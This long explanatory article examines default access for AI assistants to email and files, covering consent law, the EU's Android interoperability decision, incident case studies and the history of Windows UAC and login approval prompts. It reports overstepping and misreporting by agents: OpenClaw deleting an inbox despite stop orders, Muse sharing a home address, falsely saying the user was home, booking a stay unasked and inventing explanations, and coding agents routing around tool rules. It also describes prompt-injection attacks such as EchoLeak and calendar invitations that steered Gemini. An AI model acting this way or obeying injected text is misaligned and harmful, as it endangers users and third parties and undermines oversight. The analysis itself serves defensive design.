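Windows Central's *You won* reported early in 2026 that Microsoft was rethinking the feature. In October, TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* described Context Vault, an alternative in testing. People must install this separate app from Microsoft's store, and it can search only what they put into it. Microsoft has gone from recording the screen unless the user objects to testing an app that collects nothing automatically. The early reaction to Context Vault was still negative, so a cautious default may not be enough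 to win back people who already dislike the idea.

### Should an assistant start with access?

The best argument for turning access on by default is that it helps people who would never find the setting. Pension schemes are the usual precedent. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement plan when their employer enrolled them automatically. Most people want savings when they retire, and anyone who doesn't want the plan can leave it.

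An assistant that reads email differs from a pension plan in two ways. Nobody has shown that most people want such an assistant, and its effects are harder to reverse. A worker who leaves a pension plan stops contributing, but a person who turns off an assistant can't undo its reading of their mailbox and may not be able to recover what it has already sent to a company's servers. Asking everyone once during set-up would also reach people who never open their settings, and would let them decide for themselves. People's tendency to keep default settings is at least as good a reason to ask that question as to turn access on by default.

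Supporters also say that an assistant without context is of little use, which is true of some tasks. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which describes what assistants can do on Android phones, gives the example of a user whose partner sends a message asking about a flight. The assistant finds the flight number in the user's email and displays it without being asked. To do that, it must already have access to both the messages and the email.

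For many tasks, the assistant can wait to request access until the user asks for something. If the user asks for a flight confirmation, for example, the reason for opening the mailbox is obvious. The need for context justifies default access only for unprompted suggestions, because the assistant has to read the user's data before the user sees any benefit. The drawback of opt-in is that some people will never discover suggestions they would have liked, though a company could reduce this problem by offering the feature after the user has made a few similar requests.

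Opponents of default-on access reply that doing nothing is not consent. The cookie experiment supports them, since the share of people accepting everything rose from almost none to more than four in five when the boxes started out ticked. Leaving a box ticked is weak evidence of what a person wants, but so is leaving it empty, which means opponents can't treat everyone who does nothing as having refused.

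The better reason to prefer opt-in is that people who want the assistant can turn it on later, having lost only some convenience, while people who don't want it have already lost some privacy by the time they notice it is on. Suppose that four in five people would welcome the access and nobody ever changes the default. Default-on would still do more harm than good if the average harm to each person who didn't want it were more than four times the average benefit to each person who did. The harm is close to zero for a calendar of public holidays, but for a mailbox containing medical results it could plausibly exceed four times the benefit, although nobody has measured this.

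### Other people's words

A mailbox also contains messages from people who had no say in whether an assistant would read them. They may have written to a friend, a doctor or a lawyer, expecting perhaps nobody else to see the message. Senders have never had complete control, since recipients can show a letter to someone else and email companies already scan messages for spam. An assistant goes further because it can read every message from every correspondent, combine them and answer questions about them, without the recipient deciding to share any particular message.

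This objection applies to opt-in as well, since a user can't consent on behalf of their friends. The default changes how often those friends are exposed. Suppose a woman lets no assistant read her messages but belongs to a group chat with five other people. If each of the five has a 10% chance of having turned on an assistant that reads the chat, the chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the assistant is on by default and each has an 80% chance of leaving it on, the chance is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. The percentages are invented, and friends don't choose independently of each other, but the example illustrates how little one person's refusal can achieve. In a conversation with just one friend, her exposure would rise from 10% to 80%.

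Opt-in therefore gives third parties some protection, but much less in groups than in private conversations. Signal's block protected them more because it covered the whole app, whatever each user decided about Recall. A messaging company has reason to act on behalf of everyone in a conversation, although its motives may be partly commercial, as they may have been when WeChat stopped working with the Doubao phone.

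### What European data protection law requires

Article 25(2) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that, by default, an organisation process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

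Article 25(2) can permit default-on access, depending largely on how the company defines the purpose. If the purpose is to find one flight confirmation, the assistant needs access to the mailbox only briefly. If the purpose is "helping with daily life", almost any data could look necessary. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific, so regulators could reject such a loose description, but only if they took up the case. The rule binds whoever decides why and how to process the data, so the maker's responsibility is less clear when an assistant runs entirely on the user's device and sends the maker nothing.

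A company that relies on consent under the GDPR needs a "clear affirmative act" from the user, and in October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not qualify. A separate EU directive on electronic privacy requires consent before a company stores or reads information on a person's device, unless that is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. The directive is known mainly for cookie notices, but it could apply more directly to an agent that goes through files before anyone has asked it to do anything.

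The law also protects the user's correspondents. A private person who reads their own email is exempt from the GDPR, but a company that processes the email for them is not. The user cannot consent for correspondents, so the company needs another legal ground for handling their data. It will usually claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the correspondents' interests.

Privacy law does not guarantee that websites give visitors a neutral choice. In August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect, Utz and colleagues collected consent notices from popular European websites and examined 1,000 of them. More than half steered visitors towards accepting, and most offered only a button to confirm.

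### Rival assistants on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law, requires Google to give other companies' services the same access to Android features that its own services have. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants, and adopted a binding decision on July 16. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), users should start to notice the changes in July 2027.

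The decision covers 11 features that rivals need to compete with Gemini. They include starting an assistant by voice, reading data that apps store on the phone, following what is on the screen and operating other apps. Google must open almost all of them by August 1, 2027, and has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Rival assistants still aren't on by default, because a user has to install one and consent to its access. But Google is not allowed to impose "additional user friction" on rivals or hide the controls in cumbersome settings. If Gemini can read the screen after the user answers one question, Google can't require five for a competitor's assistant. It could still require more questions for every assistant, including Gemini. The DMA therefore addresses the unequal treatment that Heer worried about on the Mac, but doesn't settle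 how much any assistant should have to ask.

According to the European Commission, an assistant can read the data that apps store on the phone only if both the app and the user have chosen to share it. A messaging service could therefore protect everyone in a conversation by refusing to share its data. For live input from the screen, microphone and camera, the Commission mentions only the user's consent and awareness, on the same terms that apply to Google.

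Google objects that the decision weakens Android's security. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, by two of its security executives (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), argues that phone makers currently vet any assistant before giving it deep access, and that other companies have less reason to protect the device. It warns that scammers could persuade people to grant access to a malicious app, and that prompt injection could make a legitimate assistant act against its user. Apple (2026) similarly told the Commission in May that its draft measures would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Because both companies have their own assistants to protect from competition, their argument needs checking, but it shouldn't be dismissed on that basis.

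The Commission accepted part of it. For five of the features, including operating apps through the screen and reading the data they store, Google may require an assistant to meet privacy and security standards first. Kleidermacher and Liderman reply that users will be able to bypass this certification, and that outside bodies could certify an assistant without any oversight by Google. The claim about oversight seems overstated. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, points out that Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certification, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm. The analysis instead criticises the Commission for giving Google too much control. Google will write the conditions for access to the five features, which are the ones rivals need most, although the Commission had refused to give Apple that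 kind of discretion in an earlier case.

Google's argument is stronger for the microphone, camera and screen. Continuous access to them is not among the five features, so an assistant won't need certification to get it. Kleidermacher and Liderman say such hidden access is what malware writers want. Their fraud figures don't show how large the danger is, because they measure scams in general, not scams that used an assistant's access. Twelve outside experts signed the post, several of them from companies that test and certify products and could gain work from stricter certification. Even so, the Commission is relying heavily on the user to refuse the wrong app, and a microphone left on in a room picks up people who never saw the request.

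Google announced in late September 2026 that it had appealed to the EU's General Court, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reported. An appeal does not by itself suspend the decision, so unless a court intervenes, Google must publish draft conditions for certification by February 1, 2027, and start accepting applications on May 1.

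## What goes wrong when an agent already has access to email and files?

An agent that can read someone's email and files can cause harm in three ways. An outsider can steer it through text it reads. It can make a mistake or overreach on its own. It can also pass private data to its maker or to other people without the user realising. A permission prompt that helps against one of these may not help against another.

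### When an outsider steers the agent

Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that an attacker can steal data by prompt injection only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and has some way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads messages from strangers, has access to private data, and can send that data out. For example, a fake flight confirmation might contain hidden instructions to forward a bank statement. If the agent never opens mail from strangers, the instructions don't reach it. If it opens the fake but has no access to bank statements, it has nothing to forward. If it can read both but can't send anything, it might show the statement in its answer, where only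 the user would see it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft even if the model is fooled, which makes it a more reliable defence than training the model to recognise malicious text, which works often but not always.

For an email assistant, each condition is hard to remove. The mailbox holds both private data and text from strangers, and replying to people is part of the job. Data can also leave without an email being sent, so asking the user to approve each email doesn't cover every route. For example, if an app automatically loads images from the web, the address it requests can contain private data.

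EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, met all three conditions. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email, documents and chats. The attacker only had to send the worker an email containing hidden text. If the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with company material, and the hidden text could lead it to leak some of that material through content the app loaded automatically. The worker didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's filters against injected instructions and outside links. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. There is no known case of an attacker using EchoLeak to steal data.

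Two months later, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed that calendar invitations could carry an attack just as emails could. They hid instructions in invitations, which Google Calendar normally displayed before the user had accepted them. Gemini read the invitations when the user asked about the day's appointments. In the demonstrations, it then deleted events, started a video call and, in a home with connected devices, opened the shutters and turned on the boiler. The researchers had told Google in February 2025. Google said it had since added defences, including more confirmations before sensitive actions, and that it knew of no real attacks.

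Most people would consider their calendar less sensitive than their email, and many of these demonstrations didn't involve stealing anything. To turn on a boiler, an attacker needs only a way to get text to the agent and a tool the agent can misuse. Willison's conditions apply to theft. If a company closed every route out of a mailbox, its contents would stay private, but an attacker might still be able to get the agent to delete them.

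### When the agent goes wrong by itself

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. According to Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the agent had instructions to "confirm before acting" but began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when told to. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the losses in the same incident as files, but Yue's own posts were about email.

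Yue said the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to handle at once. The software condensed the earlier part and lost her instruction. She messaged the agent several times from her phone, telling it to stop, then ran to the computer to halt it.

There was no permission prompt in this incident. Yue had asked the model to check with her, but her request was only a sentence in a long conversation, with nothing to enforce it. Yan also concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. With an enforced approval, the software around the model holds back the delete command until the user presses a button, even if the model has lost the instruction.

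A dispute over Meta's agent Muse shows how an agent can overreach even if it follows its instructions. Within days of Muse's release on September 22, 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) retells the Guardian's report of what followed. A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was available, and Muse immediately said yes. Muse agreed on a price with him and sent him Robb's address. Usman drove there with his wife and daughter and wrote that he had arrived. Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later, Muse apologised in Robb's name for being "tied up".

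Robb and Meta disagree about what he had authorised. He had entered his address as the pickup location, but he told the Guardian that he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers or to accept low offers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing message setting let Muse act, and Robb expected another approval before anyone visited. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said he had contacted Robb. He also said that Meta had looked into similar reports and repeatedly found that Muse had followed users' direct instructions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026). In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) wrote that it was unclear at the time whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorisation it already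 had.

Both accounts could be true. A pickup address is useless unless a buyer eventually receives it, so entering one could reasonably count as permission to share it. Robb could just as reasonably assume that he would choose who received it and when. A single setting covered both answering questions about the keyboard and inviting a stranger to his home, and he couldn't allow one without the other. The claim that he was at home is harder to defend, because it was false and permission to reply to messages doesn't include permission to make up where the user is. It also misled Usman, who had agreed to nothing and thought he was talking to Robb throughout.

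Robb reportedly then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but when he tested it with friends, Muse sent the address again. This detail comes from Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, a retelling on a site about AI mishaps, so it needs some caution. If it is right, Robb, like Yue, relied on a chat instruction when he needed a setting that the software would enforce.

Meta had tried to prevent such problems without asking users to approve every action. Axios reports that a component called Sentinel allows each action Muse suggests, blocks it or requires the user's approval. Executives told Axios that, to avoid approval fatigue, Muse asks about more sensitive actions and lets through lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. A system that judges by the type of action will miss the difference between an apparently low-risk reply to a buyer and a riskier one that includes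 a home address.

*‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a Meta employee who said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. This is harder to explain as a borderline case, because spending money that the user can't recover is clearly a sensitive action. If the employee's account is accurate, the check either failed or never applied.

### When data travels further than the user realised

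The best-known complaint about Muse reading private data is the least certain. In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read his Messages conversations on his Mac without permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) went further, stating in its summary that Muse uploaded old and new messages to Meta's cloud even when users had told it not to.

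IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026) reports that Meta denied this could have happened without Aten's consent. Andy Stone, a communications executive, said that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and a separate connector for Messages. Singleton added that the Messages options stay greyed out until Full Disk Access is on, that macOS asks for its own confirmation, and that Muse then restarts. He said that a bug in Muse could not bypass the protections in macOS. But Aten had reported that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages.

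Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested part of Meta's explanation. He added code to his own Mac app, which runs outside Apple's sandbox as Muse does, to try to open the database where Messages stores conversations. macOS refused because the app lacked Full Disk Access. When the app tried to go through Terminal, which had that access, macOS displayed a dialog asking whether the app could control Terminal. Reece thought Aten would have noticed such a dialog. He also concluded that Muse had made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications, so an agent's description of its own actions is poor evidence of what it did.

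In November, Reuters found a route that Reece had not tested. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reports that Muse surprised a Meta employee by reminding her to answer her sister on Signal. She was sure she had never given it access to other apps. Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used the accessibility and screenshot tools. In both cases it bypassed Meta's "Connector" tool for linking apps and relied on permissions from its initial set-up. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

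The Mac result matters for Aten's case because an app that can see the screen can read a conversation displayed there without opening the database, so it wouldn't need Full Disk Access. Nobody has shown that this happened to Aten, and the test involved Signal, not Messages. Still, the result means Reece's experiment and Aten's account could both be correct. Stone's statement was right about the database but probably too broad about everything else on a Mac.

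Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts called the cases Reuters described "isolated incidents" and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The claim about permissions may be true in the employee's case as well. Her colleague found that Muse was set up by default with permission to read notifications on Android. The warning Android usually shows before someone grants this permission mentions the text of messages but doesn't name Signal, and someone installing an assistant may expect it to learn only that a message has arrived. Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but the notification contains readable text unless the user has told Signal to hide it.

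Some of the alarming messages from Muse may not have contained anyone's data. One employee, who had been chatting with it about fishing weather, suddenly received balances for accounts at two banks. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to another user. According to Constantin, a member of Meta's AI team said in early November that Muse appeared to invent messages, often about money or security, in response to built-in prompts to contact users between sessions. Roberts said Meta had already dealt with many of these hallucinations. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real, and the employee had no way to know.

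Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts, largely from a group that Meta employees use to report problems. Muse had over 10 million downloads at the time. The posts are good evidence that unwanted behaviour occurred, but not a reliable measure of how often it affects ordinary users.

Even when an agent behaves as intended, its maker may hold a lot of the user's data. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Singleton has acknowledged that Meta could technically access the data there, although its policy forbids this. A user who connects a mailbox therefore has to trust Meta to follow that policy, as well as trusting the agent.

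Data can also be exposed on the user's own computer. In July 2024 a developer showed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted, in a place where other programs could read them. If a user had pasted a private email into a chat, any program on the machine could have opened that copy, even though macOS still protected the original in the Mail folder. After the press asked about the problem, OpenAI released a version that encrypted the conversations.

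### What 290 reports of damaged and leaked files have in common

Individual stories about famous products may not be typical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where software developers discuss bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

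In 158 of the 290 reports, an agent had caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. Zhong and colleagues defined their categories by analysing 100 reports by hand. They then had an AI agent label all 290, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Nearly all the reports concern coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's machine. Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords for online services. In 42% of these reports, the damage extended beyond the programming project. Agents erased home directories and, in one case, documents in iCloud. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the user had permanently lost some or all of the data, or could not undo a leak.

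Most reports had more than one cause, so the counts in the table overlap.

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| **The model** | **168** |
| Took a wrong action | 130 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Followed instructions injected by an outsider | 21 |
| **The software that runs the model's commands** | **218** |
| Its safeguards failed | 147 |
| Its rules were too rigid for the task | 130 |
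| **The user's review** | **105** |
| The user had approved actions automatically | 80 |
| The prompt was uninformative | 31 |

Wrong actions included deleting files the user had asked the agent to archive, and searching an entire home directory for a file that was in the project. In 28 of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long session, the failure Yue described. Safeguards often failed because they covered only one way of doing something. In 77 reports, the agent used ordinary system commands, which the rules on its built-in tools did not cover. For example, when a rule blocked those tools from reading a file, the agent could still display it with a command.

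Rigid rules caused harm more indirectly, because people turn them off when they block legitimate work. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that it could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 automatic approvals differ from the other kind of failure in user review because these users had no dialog to misread. They had let the agent run without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues attribute this choice to fatigue, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but bug reports rarely show why someone chose a setting, and some users may have wanted the work done faster.

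The 31 uninformative prompts did appear, but they showed a command without saying what it would do to the user's files, so careful reading wouldn't have helped. For example, a prompt might ask for permission to run a project's set-up script, which developers do all the time. Approving it authorises any code in the script, including code that copies a password. Six of the 105 reports involved both failures, which is why the counts of 80 and 31 add up to more than 105.

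These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. To calculate a rate, Zhong and colleagues would have needed the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, which public reports don't include. Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex for 61, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more likely to report bugs on GitHub.

The proportions within the collection may mislead too. Wrong actions outnumber prompt injections by about six to one, but prompt injections may be undercounted, because developers usually notice a lost folder but may never find out that a password has leaked. In 8% of the reports where the affected user's awareness was known, the user remained unaware, and security researchers had brought the case to light. The collection also can't show how often prompts work, because people don't file bug reports when a prompt stops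 a deletion. And developers who let an agent run hundreds of commands face different risks from someone whose assistant sorts email.

### Would a prompt have helped?

The table shows, for each case, whether the user saw a prompt, whether a prompt could have shown what was about to go wrong, and whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had less access. Some entries are judgements, because the public accounts don't describe every dialog.

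| Case | Did the user see a prompt? | Could a prompt have revealed the harm? | Would narrower access have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | No | Hardly. The data left through content that the app loaded by itself | Yes, if Copilot had not searched email from outsiders |
| Calendar invitations and Gemini (2025) | Apparently not before the demonstrated actions | Yes. Opening the shutters has nothing to do with listing appointments | Yes, if Gemini could not control devices or delete events while reading invitations |
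| OpenClaw and Yue's inbox (2026) | No, only an instruction in the chat | Yes, by listing the messages before deletion | Yes, with read-only access |
| Muse and Robb's address (2026) | Not before it sent the address | Yes, by showing the address and the recipient | Yes, if Muse had not had the address until a sale was agreed with him |
| Muse and the Airbnb booking (2026) | No, by the employee's account | Yes, by showing the price and the terms | Yes, if Muse could not make payments |
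| Muse and Aten's messages (2026) | Disputed | Unknown, because the route is unknown | Probably, if Muse could reach neither the database nor the screen |
| Muse and Signal messages (2026) | Probably at set-up, but not at the time of reading | Only in general terms | Yes, if notifications and the screen had been off limits |
| ChatGPT's Mac app (2024) | No | No. The weakness was in how the app stored data | Only by limiting other programs' access to the stored chats |
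| Reports with automatic approval (80) | No, users had turned prompts off | Sometimes, if the prompt described the effect | Often, where the damage was outside the project |
| Reports with uninformative prompts (31) | Yes | Not as worded | Often, for the same reason |

Permission prompts work best when the agent is about to take a visible step. Yue would have recognised a list of messages she wanted to keep, and Robb would have recognised his own address. In both cases, the information needed for a good decision was available just before the harm, and the user was best placed to judge it. But the prompt would have had to come from software that the model couldn't overrule.

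Reading is harder to catch this way. The person with the Signal messages had presumably agreed to something when she installed Muse, but she did so before her sister wrote to her. A more explicit warning that named Signal might have changed her answer. With EchoLeak, a worker had good reason to let Copilot search the company's documents, so an accurate prompt would have described access they wanted. Asking again before each search wouldn't have exposed the hidden instructions either, since the worker had just asked a question that required a search.

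Each "yes" in the table's third column also depends on the user reading the prompt. Robb turned on Muse to avoid dealing with every message about a keyboard. If it had first asked him to approve ten harmless replies, he might have approved the eleventh, with his address in it, just as quickly. Asking only when a message contained an address would have been more likely to work, but the designers would have had to anticipate that addresses were the problem.

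Narrower access looks more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Meta told Axios that Muse already lets users separate read access from write access and limit a permission to one task or period. But to set the right limit, Robb would have had to guess, before the first buyer wrote, that the pickup address should be withheld.

The limits also make the agents less useful, which the table doesn't show. If Copilot ignored all email from outsiders, it couldn't answer a question about what a customer had asked for. With read-only access, OpenClaw could have suggested which of Yue's messages to delete, but she would have had to delete them herself.

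## How can a permission prompt add security?

A permission prompt can protect people who never read it. The program has no access until someone answers, and developers have a reason to change a program whose prompts keep annoying users. So evidence that people click through prompts doesn't settle whether the prompts are useful.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended that a system refuse access by default and list the conditions for granting it. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who needs it and will complain, while a mistake in a rule that blocks access tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice. They also wanted protection to be so easy to use that people apply it "routinely and automatically".

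Those two recommendations can conflict. If a system refuses by default, people have to make an effort each time they want to grant access. If that takes too much effort, they look for a way to grant everything at once, as some Mac users do with Full Disk Access.

Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access. They expected such a rule to discourage abuse and to give a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. A permission prompt is a prescript. Its friction could add security in five ways, each of which needs different evidence.

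| What friction might do | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Inform a choice | People refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, and can say what they approved |
| Limit how many programs hold access | Fewer programs have the access than if they got it automatically |
| Interrupt an attack | Attacks succeed less often, including attacks by people who expect the prompt |
| Push developers to request less | Programs do the same work with fewer requests |
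| Record who decided | An investigator can establish what someone allowed, and when |

Users need to read a permission prompt carefully only when it is meant to inform their choice. To interrupt an attack, for instance, they may just need to notice a request they didn't expect.

### The prompt that was meant to annoy

Windows Vista, released in 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC), a prompt that appears when a program tries to change the system. Most home users had been running Windows as administrators, so any program they started could make such changes. Under UAC, even an administrator's programs start with ordinary rights. When a program needs more rights, Windows dims the screen and shows the dialog on a separate desktop, where other programs can't imitate or alter it.

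In April 2008 David Cross, a manager on the team that developed UAC, told a security conference that Microsoft had added it "to annoy users", according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). He said he was serious. Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and developers to stop writing software that needed administrator rights.

Much of that software needed the rights only because of careless design. Some programs saved one person's settings in a part of Windows shared by everyone on the computer. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that developers could usually fix such problems with minor changes. Microsoft had been careless too. In Windows XP, people needed administrator rights even to look at the time zone, because the system didn't distinguish it from the clock. Vista separated the two and removed that requirement.

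Microsoft published figures on the results in October 2008, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. In Vista's first months, people saw at least one UAC prompt in 50% of sessions, where a session lasts from logging on to logging off, or at most 24 hours. This later fell to 33%, according to Fathi in *User Account Control*. The number of different applications and tasks that caused prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149.

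This is good evidence that friction can change what developers do, but some of the fall would probably have happened anyway because, as Fathi points out, people install less software as a computer ages. There was also no comparison group of Vista users without UAC. Even so, developers had an obvious reason to rewrite their programs, and the fall is what we would expect if many of them did.

Pressuring developers this way took up users' time. From Vista's test versions onwards, users asked for a way to exempt programs they trusted. Microsoft refused because, as Russinovich explains, an installer gets administrator rights once, and a developer could have used that moment to add the program to the exempt list and never fixed the code. Microsoft therefore kept showing users prompts about programs they already trusted, to get developers to fix them.

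Microsoft was less strict with its own software. Windows itself caused about 40% of all UAC prompts, and after Vista's first big update, Windows components caused 29 of the 50 most frequent ones. In Windows 7, Microsoft removed some of these prompts by letting ordinary users do more, and others by letting many Windows components gain administrator rights without a prompt.

Attackers then looked for ways to exploit the exempt components. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, a Microsoft security engineer posting as spoofy (2025) called the exemption "a huge hole" in Windows security. Administrator protection, Microsoft's planned successor to UAC, removes nearly all of these exemptions and so shows more prompts. In Microsoft's tests, it fully or partly blocked 78 of 79 known ways of getting around UAC.

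An assistant that can read everything without asking has a similar weakness, even if its maker is trustworthy, because prompt injection can let someone else steer it. Exempting a trusted program from permission prompts is safe only if nobody else can do that.

### What users understood

UAC was much less effective at informing people. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. These rates don't show that people chose badly, since most requests may have come from software they had just decided to install. But in one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why they had seen a UAC dialog, and some didn't remember seeing one.

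Microsoft improved on this by changing the dialog. When it tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain the prompt. Fathi does not say how many people took part in either study, and explaining a prompt in a lab doesn't show that someone would refuse a harmful request at home. Still, the difference suggests that the original wording caused some of the confusion.

In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied 45 Windows users and interviewed them about their accounts. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of an account with fewer rights or the risks of one with more. Motiee and colleagues judged that 69% did not use UAC correctly. UAC would have failed most of this group if it had depended on people understanding least privilege.

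But UAC restricted programs whether or not people understood it. While it was on, even an administrator's programs ran with ordinary rights until someone approved more. CRN reported Cross's figures that 88% of Vista users had left UAC on and that 66% of sessions had no prompts. In those sessions, people did their work without granting any program administrator rights, which the same programs would have had from the start on Windows XP. This supports the claim that friction limits access, even if no one reads the dialogs.

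UAC's success at this doesn't carry over directly to email, because UAC protects the system from unwanted changes but doesn't protect a person's data from programs that person runs. Russinovich notes that malicious software with ordinary rights can still steal or delete all of a user's data. To limit how many programs can read email, a system has to refuse access to the email itself, as macOS does.

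### Why Microsoft doesn't call it a boundary

Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust. If someone finds a serious way through a boundary, Microsoft intends to release a fix. Microsoft puts UAC in a weaker category, "defense-in-depth", for features that add some protection but have known limits. By default, it does not issue security updates for ways around them.

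UAC has flaws that users couldn't overcome even if they read every prompt perfectly. The prompt names the main program file and, if known, its publisher, but not the other code the program will load, which malware may have replaced. Programs with administrator rights also share settings with ordinary programs, so malware already on the computer can wait for the user to approve a legitimate program and then exploit it. Microsoft hoped to close these gaps while developing Vista but gave up because too many existing programs would have stopped working.

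Russinovich says the prompt was mainly for convenience. Without it, people would have had to switch to an administrator account to install software, and most would have switched once and stayed there. This makes UAC's poor record as a barrier less surprising, although the dimmed screen and separate desktop made many people think it was one.

Cross more modestly claimed that attacks once needing "zero click" from the user now needed one. UAC helped at first because most malware was written to run with administrator rights and didn't work properly without them, but malware writers who expected UAC could work around it. Neither Cross nor Fathi offered a comparison of infections on similar computers with and without UAC, which Microsoft would have needed to find out how many attacks it stopped.

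Administrator protection gives the higher rights to a separate hidden account, which removes much of the sharing that weakened UAC. Microsoft's guide for organisations, *Administrator protection*, described this as a new security boundary and promised to fix reported security bugs. Microsoft had withdrawn that description by the time the feature began to reach users. Its *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) states that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary" and is off by default.

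Microsoft treats the separation between user accounts, and between sessions, as a security boundary. Its Copilot agent for local files has its own account and session, so the limits on that agent rely on boundaries that are stronger than a permission prompt. But a boundary blocks only unauthorised access, so it doesn't protect the user if someone tricks the agent into misusing folders that the user has let it access.

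### When the attacker sends the prompt

Many organisations protect accounts with a second check after the password, often a request on the employee's phone to approve or deny the login. An attacker who has stolen only the password can't log in unless the employee approves the request. This extra step adds security because the employee knows whether they are trying to log in, and the attacker can't change that.

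Attackers responded by sending the requests over and over. In September 2022 someone got into the systems of the ride-hailing company Uber this way. Uber said the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password and then repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request, and eventually the contractor accepted one. The attacker could keep trying with almost no effort and needed only one request to be accepted.

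Microsoft said that month that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Attackers often have many passwords. If an attacker has the passwords of 100 employees, and each employee independently has a 1% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The response was to add a step called number matching, in which the login screen shows a number and the employee has to type it into their phone. An employee who isn't logging in can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by habit or to make the notifications stop. Microsoft began requiring number matching for approval requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

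An attacker can still phone the employee, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number, or display it on a fake login page. Both are harder than pressing a button repeatedly, because the attacker now has to deceive the employee about what is happening.

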